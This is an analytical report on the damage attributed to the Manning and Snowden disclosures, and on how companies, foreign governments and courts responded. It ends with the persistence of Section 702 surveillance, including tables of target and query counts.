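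In June 2011 the task force wrote that it had "high confidence" that the Iraq files would have "no direct personal impact" on current and former American leaders in Iraq. It expected the Afghan files to have no "significant impact" on operations. But it warned that the Afghan files could do "serious damage" to informants and intelligence sources, and it concluded that the leak had increased the risk to the lives of Afghans and Iraqis who cooperated with the United States.

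The report's finding about Iraq covers only American leaders, and the task force thought that local people who had helped the Americans were in more danger. The Washington Times (2017) went too far when it took the report to mean that the leak "failed to significantly affect American interests", and other outlets wrote much the same.

Gates was calmer in 2010 than most of his colleagues. In August he told the Senate Armed Services Committee that the review had so far found no sensitive intelligence sources or methods compromised by the Afghan logs, though he expected the naming of cooperative Afghans to cause significant harm. In November he called the cables embarrassing and awkward, but judged their foreign policy consequences "fairly modest". He had a reason to play down the cables, since he wanted other governments to keep talking to American diplomats, but those governments did keep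 dealing with Washington, as he predicted.

### Did anyone die because of Manning's disclosures?

In July 2010 Admiral Mike Mullen, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that Julian Assange might have on his hands "the blood of some young soldier or that of an Afghan family". Prosecutors had a chance to prove that claim at Manning's sentencing hearing three years later, where Carr was one of their first witnesses.

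Carr initially told Judge Lind that he knew of one death, that of an Afghan whom the Taliban said they had killed because the war logs identified him. Under questioning, Carr conceded that the man's name was not in the files, and Lind struck that part of his testimony, as Nextgov's *The Government Can't Connect a Single Death to Bradley Manning's Leaks* (2013) recounts. Carr also said he knew of no one named in the Afghan or Iraqi files who had been killed as a result.

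This is good evidence because Carr's staff could draw on military intelligence and had every reason to report any death they found, but they could have missed one. Carr testified that the files identified about 900 Afghans in some way, according to Our Weekly's *What's next Bradley Manning* (2013). The United Nations counted 462 assassinations of Afghan civilians in 2010, about twice as many as the year before, and a killing prompted by the logs would have looked like the others.

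The US government has not confirmed a case since. In February 2020 its barrister told a London court that some people named in the files had disappeared, but that the United States could not prove a connection. When Assange pleaded guilty in 2024, the judge noted that the government had identified no personal victim.

### What the files cost soldiers and diplomats

Carr did describe other harm. He testified that some Afghans had stopped cooperating with American troops, according to Reason's *Retired General at Manning Trial*. In the Los Angeles Times' *Manning's disclosures imperiled U.S. troops, ex-general says* (2013), he said that the Guantánamo files had stalled talks with countries that might have taken prisoners. He described both as things that had happened, but his other examples, such as the exposure of supply routes and of secret surveys of Afghan communities, were closer to risks,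 at least in the published accounts of his testimony.

US Cyber Command's study of the cables was also a forecast. The command's analysts found that the cables revealed what the United States knew about its adversaries' hacking, and they expected those adversaries to change their techniques, according to the National Security Archive's *FOIA Release Reveals Fusion Cell Assessment of 2010 WikiLeaks Impact* (2020).

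The State Department had to find and protect people who had talked to its diplomats. Staff in Washington searched the cables for the names of people at risk, and embassies warned hundreds of human rights activists, officials and business people. The department helped a few move to safer places, some abroad. In January 2011 officials told The New York Times that they knew of nobody attacked or imprisoned because of the cables, but WikiLeaks had published only about 1 percent of them by then.

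The clearest harm to an individual came after WikiLeaks released the unredacted cables in September 2011. One cable named the Ethiopian journalist Argaw Ashine in connection with a source inside the government. Officials and police questioned him about the source, and he fled the country. Some diplomats also lost their posts. The ambassador to Mexico, Carlos Pascual, resigned in March 2011 after his cables angered President Felipe Calderón, and Ecuador expelled Ambassador Heather Hodges that April over a cable about police corruption.

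### The Defense Intelligence Agency's report on Snowden

The Pentagon set up a second task force in July 2013, this time for Snowden's files. The Defense Intelligence Agency (2013), which led it, finished a 39-page initial assessment in December and called the scope of the compromised knowledge about American intelligence capabilities "staggering".

The agency studied only military material from outside the NSA, which was reviewing its own files separately. Nearly all the news stories up to then had been about NSA programmes, so the assessment left out most of what the public had read. Techdirt's *Pentagon Report That Supposedly Shows How Much Harm Snowden Caused* (2014) says the assessment also relied on two doubtful assumptions: that Snowden took every file he had touched, and that America's adversaries had them all. The agency's director, Michael Flynn, acknowledged the first when he said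 "we assume that he took" whatever he could reach.

Sanchez (2014), in *The Pentagon report on Snowden's 'grave' threat is gravely overblown*, pointed out that a Top Secret marking is itself a prediction of exceptionally grave damage, so an assessor who relies on the markings will find such damage in any large collection of Top Secret files, whatever happens to them. Sanchez could not show that the agency had reasoned this way, because censors had removed nearly all of its reasoning.

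In January 2014 Mike Rogers and Dutch Ruppersberger, the senior Republican and Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, announced that the assessment "confirms my greatest fears", in Rogers's words, and that the leaks were "likely to have lethal consequences for our troops". According to The Guardian, they said the White House had authorised them to discuss the document to undercut Snowden's account of himself. The version released to the public, which The Guardian published that May after a lawsuit, had only 12 pages, many of them mostly blank. MuckRock's *Heavily redacted Snowden impact assessment leaves out Snowden's name* reported that another requester waited a year and received one document out of 112.

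### The House committee's review

The House Intelligence Committee's longer 2016 review described two official efforts to assess the harm, which used different methods. The Pentagon examined all of the documents, roughly 1.5 million by the government's count, to find the worst that could happen. It identified 13 high-risk issues, eight of which concerned military capabilities that are redacted in the review. The committee said American troops would be at greater risk in a future conflict "if the Russian or Chinese governments have access to this information".

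The intelligence agencies assessed only the Snowden documents that had appeared in the press. They were still working on those in May 2016 and had no plans to assess the rest. Unlike earlier assessments, theirs did not consider whether the leaker was a foreign agent or recommend how to improve security. Yet the Federation of American Scientists' *DNI Issues New Policy on Leak Damage Assessments* explains that the 2014 directive calls for both.

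The committee concluded that even this limited assessment showed "massive damage", and it listed several pages of examples, but almost every word of them is redacted. In its unclassified summary, the committee stated in general terms that some disclosures "exacerbated and accelerated existing trends" that were already reducing what the agencies could collect, and that others ended "intelligence streams that had saved American lives". The second statement would be the most important evidence of actual damage if outsiders could check it.

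The claims about spending are easier to believe. The committee wrote that the government had already spent hundreds of millions of dollars on limiting the damage and would eventually spend billions. A 2015 study estimated what the NSA and CIA would spend in 2016 and 2017 to rebuild their interception capabilities, not counting better security or strained relations with companies and allies. The figure is redacted, but agencies would not usually plan to rebuild capabilities that were still working. However, the spending does not measure the value of the lost intelligence, and the agencies had an interest in a large repair budget.

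Barton Gellman, one of the journalists who received the files, replied to the summary in The Century Foundation's *House Intelligence Committee's Terrible, Horrible, Bad Snowden Report*. He went through its six examples of Snowden's dishonesty and called four of them false and a fifth hard to believe. One was the committee's claim that Snowden never earned a high school equivalency. Gellman had seen the Maryland test report, which listed a diploma number and a score of 3550, when 2250 was enough to pass. He accepted only the charge that Snowden had lied when he said he was going for epilepsy treatment.

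Gellman also doubted that Snowden had stolen the answers to an NSA employment test. When the full review came out, its source for this claim was a *Vanity Fair* article that quoted the agency's deputy director. That is weak support for a committee with access to NSA records to rely on.

Gellman's corrections show that the committee was careless with easily checked facts, which is a reason to trust it less on claims that outsiders cannot verify. The corrections do not show that its claims about damage were wrong. Gellman, who acknowledged his own stake in the matter, thought the disclosures had done much more good than harm, but he did not believe they were harmless.

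### Did surveillance targets change their behaviour?

Ruppersberger said in January 2014 that officials had "begun to see terrorists changing their methods because of the leaks". Admiral Michael Rogers, who took over the NSA that spring and is not related to Representative Mike Rogers, told The New York Times in June that he had seen groups make changes and refer to the leaks, but that he was not saying the sky was falling.

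Clapper told senators that Snowden had committed the most "massive and damaging theft of intelligence in our history". He was less alarmed at a closed briefing in autumn 2013, where he said that a review of earlier espionage cases had found that dire first forecasts "were seldom borne out", according to a passage in Techdirt's *New Study Says There's No Evidence That Terrorists Changed How They Communicate*. In a June 2014 interview excerpted in Hot Air's *Snowden took less than previously thought, says James Clapper* (2014), he still called the damage "profound".

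Two private companies searched public sources for changes after the leaks and reached opposite conclusions. In September 2014 Flashpoint Partners, which monitors jihadist websites, published a study that charted when jihadist groups had released encryption software. It also counted words such as "encryption", in English and Arabic, in more than 2.5 million posts on 38 forums, according to Vice. The words became less common after the first Snowden story in June 2013, which suggests that the leaks did not spur interest in encryption. Interest seemed to follow new software instead, such as a program for encrypting instant messages that came out in February 2013. The Register's *Jihadi terrorists DIDN'T encrypt their comms 'cos of Snowden leaks* (2014) adds that the underlying encryption methods had not changed much either.

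Recorded Future, a company that analyses online data and whose investors included the CIA's venture capital fund, had argued the reverse that May. *Al-Qaeda Encryption Technology Part 1* (2014) listed three new encryption tools that three jihadist organisations released between September and December 2013. Al-Qaeda's supporters had mostly relied on one family of programs since 2007, so the company saw this as a faster pace of innovation. *Al-Qaeda Encryption Technology Part 2* (2014) added later releases and a warning from the September tool's download page, which told users to take precautions because of news about "the cooperation of global companies with the international intelligence agencies".

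That warning is the best public evidence that the disclosures influenced a jihadist group, since PRISM was the obvious news behind it. The three releases are much weaker evidence, because there were so few and one of the tools came from the Islamic State group, which was breaking away from al-Qaeda at the time and had its own reasons to want separate software. Recorded Future also found no sign that the groups were abandoning American messaging services.

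Flashpoint's results suggest that there was no general rush to encryption among people who post on jihadist forums. But its analysts acknowledged that they could not see private messages. They also could not have detected a commander who read about the NSA and stopped using a phone, which is probably the change that would hurt the agency most. Their study therefore doesn't contradict Admiral Rogers, who was talking about particular groups that the NSA was watching.

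Some critics have blamed Snowden for deaths. After gunmen killed 130 people in Paris in November 2015, the former CIA director James Woolsey said that Snowden had blood on his hands. Investigators found that the attackers had relied heavily on new prepaid phones. A phone recovered near the Bataclan concert hall held an unencrypted text message saying that the attack was starting, and someone had installed the encrypted app Telegram on it that day. No public evidence connects the use of prepaid phones or Telegram to the leaks, and no official has named anyone who died because of the leaks.

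### Do Russia or China have the archive?

Officials' most frequent claim is that Snowden helped Russia. The House Intelligence Committee wrote that since arriving in Moscow he "has had, and continues to have, contact with Russian intelligence services". The evidence for this is redacted. The committee also cited Frants Klintsevich, a senior Russian legislator, who told NPR in June 2016 that Snowden "did share intelligence" with the Russian government. Klintsevich did not say what Snowden had shared or when, and his remark that security services get information if they can sounds more like an assumption than knowledge of the case.

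The boldest claim of harm appeared in The Sunday Times in June 2015. Unnamed British officials told the paper that Russia and China had decrypted Snowden's files, and that Britain had moved spies out of hostile countries as a result. One of the officials quoted said there was no evidence that anyone had been harmed. The article did not explain how Russia and China had got the files or broken the encryption. One of its reporters told CNN that the paper was reporting what it believed to be the government's position. The paper also removed a false statement that Greenwald's partner, David Miranda, had visited Snowden in Moscow.

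Snowden says he gave all his copies to journalists in Hong Kong and took none to Russia. The House review lends this some support, since it found that he left encrypted hard drives in Hong Kong when he flew out, though China could have obtained them there. In January 2014 a senior FBI official told The New York Times that the bureau still believed he had acted alone. The committee's account of the Pentagon review also uses the word "if", treating Russian or Chinese possession of the most dangerous files as a possibility. That account cites a Pentagon report from October 2015, four months after the Sunday Times article.

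Contact with Russian intelligence would not prove that Snowden handed anything over, since it would be surprising if the Russian services had never approached an American intelligence worker living in Moscow. Snowden is also not the only possible source. Several newsrooms and at least half a dozen people held copies, and few of them could protect a computer from a foreign intelligence service as well as the NSA can. When British police stopped Miranda at Heathrow airport in August 2013, they said he was carrying encrypted files and a piece of paper with the password to some of them. Either government could have stolen a copy without Snowden's help or knowledge, though there is no public evidence that one did.

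### What would have happened anyway?

The harm from a leak is the difference between what happened after it and what would have happened without it. Officials have mostly described only what happened afterward. Jihadist groups were worried about interception before the September 11 attacks, as The Intercept's *Snowden's Leaks Didn't Help Terrorists* (2014) pointed out, and they had been distributing encryption software since 2007. Encrypted messaging was also spreading among ordinary phone users before June 2013. If the NSA lost track of a target in 2014, the cause might have been news about PRISM or just the target's purchase of a newer phone.

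In April 2016 Clapper gave a rare estimate of the difference the leaks made, telling reporters that they had brought forward the spread of commercial encryption by seven years. He said the NSA had compared its earlier forecast with what had happened since. He did not publish the forecast, which would have had to predict the decisions of Apple, Facebook and Google several years ahead. Still, he was right to compare what happened with what would have happened without the leaks, and by his account most of the lost collection would eventually have disappeared anyway.

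### Who was judging, and what they left out

Those who assessed the harm usually had something to gain from their conclusions. Reuters reported in January 2011 that officials had privately told Congress the cables were embarrassing but had done limited damage. A congressional aide said the administration felt it had to claim serious harm in public to support its legal efforts against WikiLeaks. In 2014 members of Congress used the Defense Intelligence Agency's findings against Snowden while the agency was seeking money for its response to the leaks. Emptywheel's *Congressional Priorities for Defense Intelligence Agency* (2015) used internal records to connect the two. Snowden and the journalists who published his files also had an obvious interest in finding little harm.

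Statements against a speaker's own interest therefore deserve extra weight. Examples include Carr's admission about deaths, made as a prosecution witness, and Gellman's concession that Snowden did some harm.

None of the official assessments counts any benefit. Under the 2014 directive, their purpose is to help agencies protect secrets, so assessors look for foreign involvement and weak security, and no one has asked them to judge whether the public gained from knowing. They can therefore record a public benefit only as a loss. According to BuzzFeed News, the task force on Manning's files listed previously undisclosed civilian casualties as a danger because the press or an adversary "could" use them to reduce support for the wars. If a court stops an unlawful programme, an assessor will count only the NSA's loss of a source of information. Gellman similarly asked whether it was damage when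 Google and Yahoo encrypted the cable links that the NSA had tapped.

This gap is understandable, because a counterintelligence office has no special authority to decide what the public should know. But it means no official assessment can support the claim that either leak did more harm than good.

### What the evidence supports

Manning's disclosures put hundreds of people at risk and drove at least one journalist into exile. Because of them, the United States lost some informants and two ambassadors left their posts. The government looked hard for a death caused by the disclosures and did not find one. The files probably did not cause many deaths, though a single killing could have escaped notice. The consequences for the two wars and for American diplomacy were small compared with the predictions of 2010.

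Much less is certain about Snowden. His disclosures cost the government a great deal of money and almost certainly ended some useful surveillance of foreign targets. Officials agreed on this even when they disagreed about the scale of the damage. The public record isn't enough to judge how much intelligence the agencies lost or whether anyone died as a result. The claims that he gave America's enemies 1.5 million secrets and that terrorists learned nothing from him both go well beyond the evidence.

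## How did technology companies and other countries respond?

American officials counted the spread of encryption as part of the damage Snowden did. Encrypting data in transit stops anyone tapping a cable from reading it, but the company at either end can still read the data and hand it over under PRISM. If only the users hold the keys, the company can't hand over readable data. Companies expanded their use of both kinds of encryption after June 2013, though they had already begun much of the work.

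| Change | Before June 2013 | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted links between data centres | Google approved the project in 2012 | Google sped it up. Yahoo finished by March 2014 |
| HTTPS for web pages | Gmail used it by default from 2010. Facebook began switching users in 2012 | Yahoo Mail made it the default in January 2014 |
| Encrypted phones | iPhones encrypted some data from 2009. Android offered it as an option from 2011 | Apple extended it in September 2014. Google required it on most new phones from late 2015 |
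| End-to-end encrypted messages | Apple's iMessage had them from 2011 | WhatsApp began in November 2014 and finished in April 2016 |
| Transparency reports | Google published them from 2010, Twitter from 2012 and Microsoft from March 2013 | Facebook, Yahoo and Apple joined in 2013, Verizon and AT&T in early 2014 |

### How much did the leaks cause?

The leaks' effect is clearest at Yahoo, which announced on 18 November 2013 that it would encrypt the links between its data centers, less than three weeks after The Washington Post reported that the NSA was copying traffic from those links. Google would have encrypted its links anyway, but the leaks probably led it to finish months sooner.

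The use of HTTPS, which encrypts web traffic, grew for several reasons. Firefox users loaded fewer than a third of their pages over HTTPS at the start of 2014, half in January 2017 and about four-fifths by 2020. In May 2014 the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet, declared pervasive monitoring an attack that its designs should resist. But engineers had reasons to encrypt before the Snowden disclosures. In 2010 a free program called Firesheep let anyone in a café take over other customers' Facebook sessions.

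Cost also kept websites from adopting HTTPS until Let's Encrypt, a non-profit service, began issuing free certificates in late 2015. Its founders had started work on it in 2012, before Snowden's disclosures. Google ranked HTTPS pages slightly higher from August 2014, and in 2018 its Chrome browser began marking all other pages "not secure". Most of the growth in HTTPS came after free certificates arrived, so price and pressure from browsers probably mattered more than Snowden did.

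Apple announced in September 2014 that it could no longer unlock an iPhone running its new software, even with a warrant, because the key depended on the owner's passcode. The FBI's director, James Comey, complained the next month that the reaction to Snowden had gone too far. Google promised the same encryption for Android but relaxed the requirement in March 2015 because encryption slowed many phones. The leaks gave both companies a reason to advertise their independence from the government, but encryption also protects owners from thieves.

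WhatsApp's adoption of encryption reached the most people, more than a billion by April 2016. The encryption method came from Open Whisper Systems, a small group of developers that had released its first messaging app in 2010, before Snowden's leaks. WhatsApp's co-founder Jan Koum traced his interest in privacy to his childhood in Soviet Ukraine, where his mother avoided discussing things on the phone. Snowden probably helped to make encryption a selling point, but nobody can say whether WhatsApp would have adopted it without him. This mixed evidence is a reason to doubt Clapper's claim that the leaks brought commercial encryption forward by seven years.

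The leaks had a clearer effect on transparency reports. Companies had published counts of ordinary police requests, but the government did not let them reveal how many orders they received under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. Google and Microsoft asked the FISA Court for permission within two weeks of the first Guardian article, and Yahoo, Facebook and LinkedIn followed. In January 2014 the Justice Department agreed to a settlement that let companies report the orders in bands of 1,000 after a six-month delay, or in bands of 250 if they combined all national security requests. Yahoo then reported that orders for content had covered between 30,000 and 30,999 accounts in the first half of 2013, and Google reported between 9,000 and 9,999. Twitter sued in October 2014 to publish exact numbers and lost, and the Supreme Court declined to hear its appeal in January 2024.

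The best evidence that the disclosures prompted changes comes from Dual_EC, the random number generator with the suspected NSA trapdoor. The standards agency NIST had kept the method for six years after researchers exposed its weakness, but advised against it within days of the news reports and left it out of the final guidance in June 2015. Distrust of the NSA was still evident in 2018, when delegates to the International Organization for Standardization declined to add two newer NSA encryption methods, Simon and Speck, to a standard.

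### The forecasts of lost business

In August 2013 Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, forecast that American cloud companies would lose $22 billion to $35 billion over three years. He assumed that foreign competitors would take 10 or 20 percent of their foreign business. James Staten of the research firm Forrester also counted American customers who might leave and losses at cloud companies in other countries, and he estimated a possible loss of up to $180 billion.

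Later market figures show nothing on that scale. Amazon's cloud revenue rose from $3.1 billion in 2013 to $12.2 billion in 2016. Synergy Research Group, a market research firm, estimated that European providers' share of their own cloud market fell from 29 percent in 2017 to 15 percent in 2022.

The companies may still have lost business, because these figures don't show how much they would have grown without the leaks. The German government dropped Verizon as a supplier in 2014, and Brazil chose Swedish fighter jets over Boeing's in December 2013, though price was also a reason. In 2015 Castro's institute said the losses would probably far exceed $35 billion, but it based this on examples like these instead of a new calculation.

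Microsoft tried to meet the demand for protection from American surveillance by offering cloud services from German data centres controlled by a Deutsche Telekom subsidiary. These services cost more than its standard ones, and Microsoft stopped accepting new customers for them in 2018. Many customers seem to have disliked the surveillance but been unwilling to pay much to avoid it.

### Did people read and search less?

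Two studies looked for a chilling effect, in which people avoid lawful activity because they think someone is watching. In *Chilling Effects*, Penney (2016) counted views of 48 English Wikipedia articles from January 2012 to August 2014. Their subjects, such as dirty bombs and suicide attacks, came from a list of terrorism terms that the Department of Homeland Security uses to monitor social media. The articles averaged about 2.78 million views a month before June 2013 and 2.25 million afterwards, a fall of 19 percent.

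Penney then fitted one trend line to the months before the leaks and another to the months after, to separate a sudden drop from a gradual change. He removed the article on Hamas because fighting in Gaza had twice drawn huge numbers of readers to it. Views of the other 47 articles fell immediately by almost 694,000, or about 24 percent. Views had been growing by about 41,000 a month before the leaks and shrank by about 26,000 a month afterward.

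However, views of English Wikipedia as a whole also fell by about 15 percent at that point. Penney subtracted this and attributed the remaining drop of roughly 10 percent to the leaks, which assumes that the terrorism articles would otherwise have followed the rest of the site. He also checked 25 articles about domestic security and found no significant immediate drop. When he excluded two unusual articles, he found a drop in one version of the calculation but not in another that corrected for correlation between successive months.

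The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 may also have raised interest in terrorism just before the leaks, which would exaggerate the fall. Wikipedia's data count page views, not the number of readers or their countries. Strategic Study India (2016) puts the American share of English Wikipedia's traffic at 43 percent. Penney asked 415 internet users how likely they would be to avoid each subject if they knew the government was watching, and their average answer was 2.62 on a scale from 1 to 5. That is below the midpoint, so it only weakly supports fear as the explanation.

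*Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (Marthews and Tucker, 2014) used Google data on 282 search terms in eleven countries. Independent raters judged whether each term might get a person into trouble with the government or with a friend. After the PRISM story, searches in the United States for terms that seemed likely to cause trouble with the government fell by about 5 percent, according to Lawfare's *Catherine Tucker on Google Trends and NSA Surveillance*. Another version of the paper gives roughly 10 percent, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

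StatsChat's *Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014), from a New Zealand statistics blog, called this a "small but definite change" and criticised reports that Americans had stopped searching for forbidden words. The data covered only 2013, so they cannot show whether the change lasted. Google Trends also measures relative popularity instead of counting searches, and The Signpost's *Recent research* (2017) notes that Penney considered his Wikipedia figures more accurate for that reason. Some people probably avoided sensitive subjects for a while, but most evidently carried on as before. Neither study could observe the motives of those who changed their behaviour.

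### Brazil and the United Nations

In September 2013 Brazilian television used Snowden's files to report that the NSA had spied on President Dilma Rousseff and the state oil company Petrobras. Rousseff called off a state visit to Washington planned for October and told the UN General Assembly that such spying broke international law.

Brazil and Germany then proposed a resolution on privacy in the digital age, which the General Assembly adopted without a vote on 18 December. The United States and its allies had obtained softer wording, changing an early draft's reference to "human rights violations" that might result from surveillance abroad to its "negative impact" on human rights. The resolution was not binding, but it helped lead to the appointment of the first UN special rapporteur on privacy in 2015. Rousseff visited Washington that June. Her government had by then dropped a plan to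 make internet companies store Brazilians' data in Brazil.

### Germany's inquiry into its own service

In October 2013 Chancellor Angela Merkel complained to President Obama that the NSA appeared to have monitored her mobile phone, and said publicly that spying among friends was unacceptable. German prosecutors investigated but dropped the case in 2015 because they lacked evidence that would stand up in court.

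A German parliamentary inquiry from 2014 to 2017 revealed more about the country's foreign intelligence service, the BND, than about the NSA. From 2004 to 2008 the BND tapped cables in Frankfurt and gave the NSA some of the traffic. At Bad Aibling in Bavaria it searched satellite communications for selectors that the NSA supplied. Over the years it rejected about 40,000 of these selectors, many of them aimed at European governments and companies, but often only after it had searched for them. The BND also spied on allied governments independently of the NSA. Merkel testified in 2017 that she had not known about this.

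Parliament responded in 2016 with a law that openly allowed the BND to intercept foreigners' communications at internet exchanges inside Germany. In May 2020 the Constitutional Court found the law unconstitutional, because the constitution's guarantee of private communications also protects foreigners abroad. A replacement law passed in 2021 kept bulk interception but created an independent council to approve and check it.

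### Britain writes its powers down

Campaign groups challenged GCHQ at the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a court that hears complaints about the British intelligence services. In December 2014 the tribunal held that mass interception of the kind revealed under Tempora could be lawful. In February 2015 it ruled against the agencies for the first time in 15 years. It found that Britain's rules for receiving PRISM and Upstream material had been unlawful because the public could not read them, but that this had ended two months earlier, after the government disclosed the rules during the case. That summer the tribunal revealed that GCHQ had kept some of Amnesty International's communications too long. Amnesty's American branch had earlier lost its case in the US Supreme Court because it lacked such proof of surveillance.

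Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016 explicitly authorised bulk interception, bulk hacking and the bulk collection of communications data. It also let ministers order internet companies to keep records for up to a year of the sites their customers visited, but a judicial commissioner had to approve ministers' warrants before they took effect. In February 2025 Apple withdrew end-to-end encryption for iCloud backups from British customers after reports that the government had used the Act to secretly order the company to provide access.

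In May 2021, the European Court of Human Rights ruled on the older British system in *Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom*. It found violations of privacy and free expression because no independent body had approved the bulk warrants, warrant applications had not described the kinds of search terms (selectors) to be used, and analysts had not needed prior internal approval for selectors linked to individuals. But the court accepted bulk interception itself if safeguards applied at every stage, and it found no violation in the rules for receiving intelligence from foreign agencies.

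France made a similar choice in 2015, passing laws that authorised automated analysis of internet metadata and the interception of international communications. In all three countries, the disclosures led to clearer rules and more supervision, but also to a firmer legal basis for much of the surveillance that had alarmed people in 2013.

### Transfers of data from Europe to the United States

The largest legal effect of Snowden's documents abroad was on commerce. EU law lets companies send personal data freely to another country only if the European Commission finds that the country protects the data adequately. Since 2000 the Commission had accepted an arrangement called Safe Harbor, under which American companies promised to follow privacy principles.

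In June 2013 Max Schrems, an Austrian law student, complained to the Irish regulator that PRISM made Facebook's transfers of personal data to the United States unsafe. The regulator refused to investigate because it considered itself bound by the Commission's Safe Harbor decision. The case reached the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, which annulled Safe Harbor in October 2015 (*Schrems I*). The court held that data protection abroad had to be "essentially equivalent" to Europe's, and that general access by authorities to the content of communications violated the essence of the right to privacy.

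By then the United States had changed some of its rules. In January 2014 Obama issued Presidential Policy Directive 28 (PPD-28), which required agencies to protect foreigners' personal information as well as Americans'. It limited the use of data collected in bulk to six purposes, including counterterrorism and cybersecurity. The Commission relied on this directive when it approved the next arrangement, Privacy Shield, in 2016. Privacy Shield also let Europeans complain to an ombudsperson at the State Department.

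In July 2020 the Court of Justice annulled Privacy Shield too (*Schrems II*). The judges found that American surveillance law still allowed more collection than was strictly necessary, that PPD-28 gave Europeans no rights they could enforce in court, and that the ombudsperson could not bind the intelligence agencies. Companies could still use standard contracts to transfer data, but had to check whether the law in the receiving country would prevent the contracts from protecting it. In 2023 the Irish regulator fined Facebook's owner, Meta, €1.2 billion for transferring data under such contracts.

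President Biden tried to answer the court's objections with Executive Order 14086 in October 2022. The order required surveillance to be necessary and proportionate to listed objectives, and replaced most of PPD-28. Europeans can now complain to an official in the intelligence director's office and then appeal to a Data Protection Review Court, which can order agencies to delete data. The review court's judges come from outside the government, but the court is part of the Justice Department and never tells people whether the United States collected their data. The Commission accepted these safeguards in July 2023 and approved the EU-US Data Privacy Framework.

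### The framework in the courts

Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, asked the EU's General Court to annul the framework and lost on 3 September 2025. The judges accepted that the review court was sufficiently independent. Baker McKenzie's *EU-US Data Privacy Framework still business as usual* explains that they also accepted its review after collection as enough judicial oversight. According to Engadget's *European court rules in favor of the latest US and EU data*, they noted that the Commission could suspend or repeal its decision if American law changed.

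Latombe appealed on 31 October, according to WilmerHale's *European Court of Justice to Review Challenge to EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework* (2025). The notice on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, shows that he still wants the whole decision annulled. The Court of Justice has struck down both earlier arrangements. Nash (2025), in *The European Commission’s Rejection of Latombe*, called the framework politically fragile, untested at that court and vulnerable to changes in Washington.

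Changes in Washington have already weakened this arrangement. The Commission had counted on the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board to check how agencies applied Biden's order. In January 2025 President Trump removed two Democratic members, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten. The chair was already leaving, so the five-seat board was left with one member, a Republican. The Record reported that without a quorum the board could not open new projects, though its staff could continue approved ones.

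A federal judge ruled the removals illegal in May, but the appeals court in Washington put that ruling on hold on 1 July. The court thought the government would probably win because the law creating the board did not clearly limit the president's power to remove members, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*. The two men argued that the board could not do its job without them, but the court replied that the Supreme Court had allowed removals from other agencies despite similar arguments (D.C. Circuit, 2025). The case was still undecided in November 2026, when James (2026) urged the court to protect the board's independence from the president in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*.

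The board still issues reports, including one in April 2026 that supported Section 702. Senator Wyden dismissed it as the work of a former Trump appointee. A spokesperson said staff reports were allowed under rules the full board had adopted in 2024, according to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026). PCLOB's *Events and Press* page describes talks with the EU's justice commissioner about the board's continuing role. But the board now has only one member, whom the president can apparently remove at will, so it is a much weaker check than the bipartisan board the Commission relied on in 2023.

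On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president could dismiss a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces companies' promises under the framework, without cause. noyb, the campaign group Schrems founded, counted 259 references to the FTC in the European Commission's decision and argued in *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers* that EU law requires an independent regulator. It added that the review court's independence rests only on an executive order, which a president can change at any time.

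*EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* (Duball, 2026) reports that American and European officials do not think the ruling endangers the framework. Louisa Klingvall of the European Commission said the ruling mainly affected the commercial rules, not government access to data. That is a fair answer about the FTC, but it leaves out the review court's dependence on the president. In July, the EU's data protection regulators asked the Commission to review the framework.

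In November 2026 the framework was still in force, with more than 3,700 participating organisations. Joe Jones of the International Association of Privacy Professionals said in Euronews' *EU court upholds smooth transfer of data from Europe to US* (2025) that overturning it would do more economic damage than the earlier annulments did, partly because companies now use transferred data to train AI models. Latombe's appeal concerns a judgment about American law as it stood in 2023, so later changes to the law may not help him. They could help Schrems more, who was preparing a new challenge but had not filed it. When a national court refers such a case to the Court of Justice, as happened twice before, the Court can consider what has changed since the Commission's decision.

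## Why has Section 702 surveillance continued since its disclosure?

Snowden's first two disclosures, in June 2013, revealed the bulk collection of Americans' phone records and the PRISM programme. Congress ended the phone-records programme in 2015, but it renewed Section 702, the law that authorised PRISM, in 2018 and 2024. The number of Section 702 targets has roughly quadrupled since 2013. The law lapsed on 12 June 2026, but a court approval lets the collection continue until March 2027.

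Section 702 surveillance continued while the bulk phone records programme ended, mainly because reviewers who saw the classified evidence found Section 702 useful and the phone records nearly useless. Congress has mostly argued about how freely the FBI should be able to search the Section 702 data for information about Americans, which the reviewers' finding does not settle.

### The numbers since 2013

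| Year | Section 702 targets | FBI searches for Americans |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 89,138 | The FBI did not count them |
| 2017 | 129,080 | Not published |
| 2021 | 232,432 | About 3.4 million (old method) |
| 2022 | 246,073 | About 204,000 (old method) or 119,383 (new method) |
| 2023 | 268,590 | 57,094 |
| 2024 | 291,824 | 5,518 |
| 2025 | 349,823 | 7,413 |

The latest figures come from ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026). The number of targets has risen every year except 2020. The agencies count two email addresses as two targets unless they know that one person uses both, so some of the growth may come from people opening more accounts.

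Section 702 also covers more subjects than it used to. In April 2025 the FISA Court approved a certification for intelligence on the international drug trade, which Congress had allowed the year before. The court had refused the first version because the NSA's and CIA's procedures did not state the stricter test the law applies to information about Americans.

The FBI's searches for Americans, known as US-person queries, are harder to compare. The FBI used to count every search, so five searches for one email address counted as five. It now counts each search term once, as the CIA does. The figures 204,000 and 119,383 both describe the year to November 2022, although some accounts present them as successive falls.

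The 2021 total is also less alarming than it looks. About 1.9 million of the search terms concerned potential victims of foreign hackers trying to break into critical infrastructure, according to *FBI Warrantless Searches of US Persons under FISA Over Reported* (2022). The FBI ran these terms in large batches, and if one term in a batch of 50 concerns an American, it counts all 50 as concerning Americans. Even without those batches, searches fell by more than 80 percent the next year, probably in part because the FBI changed its software in 2021 to leave Section 702 data out of searches unless an agent chose to include it.

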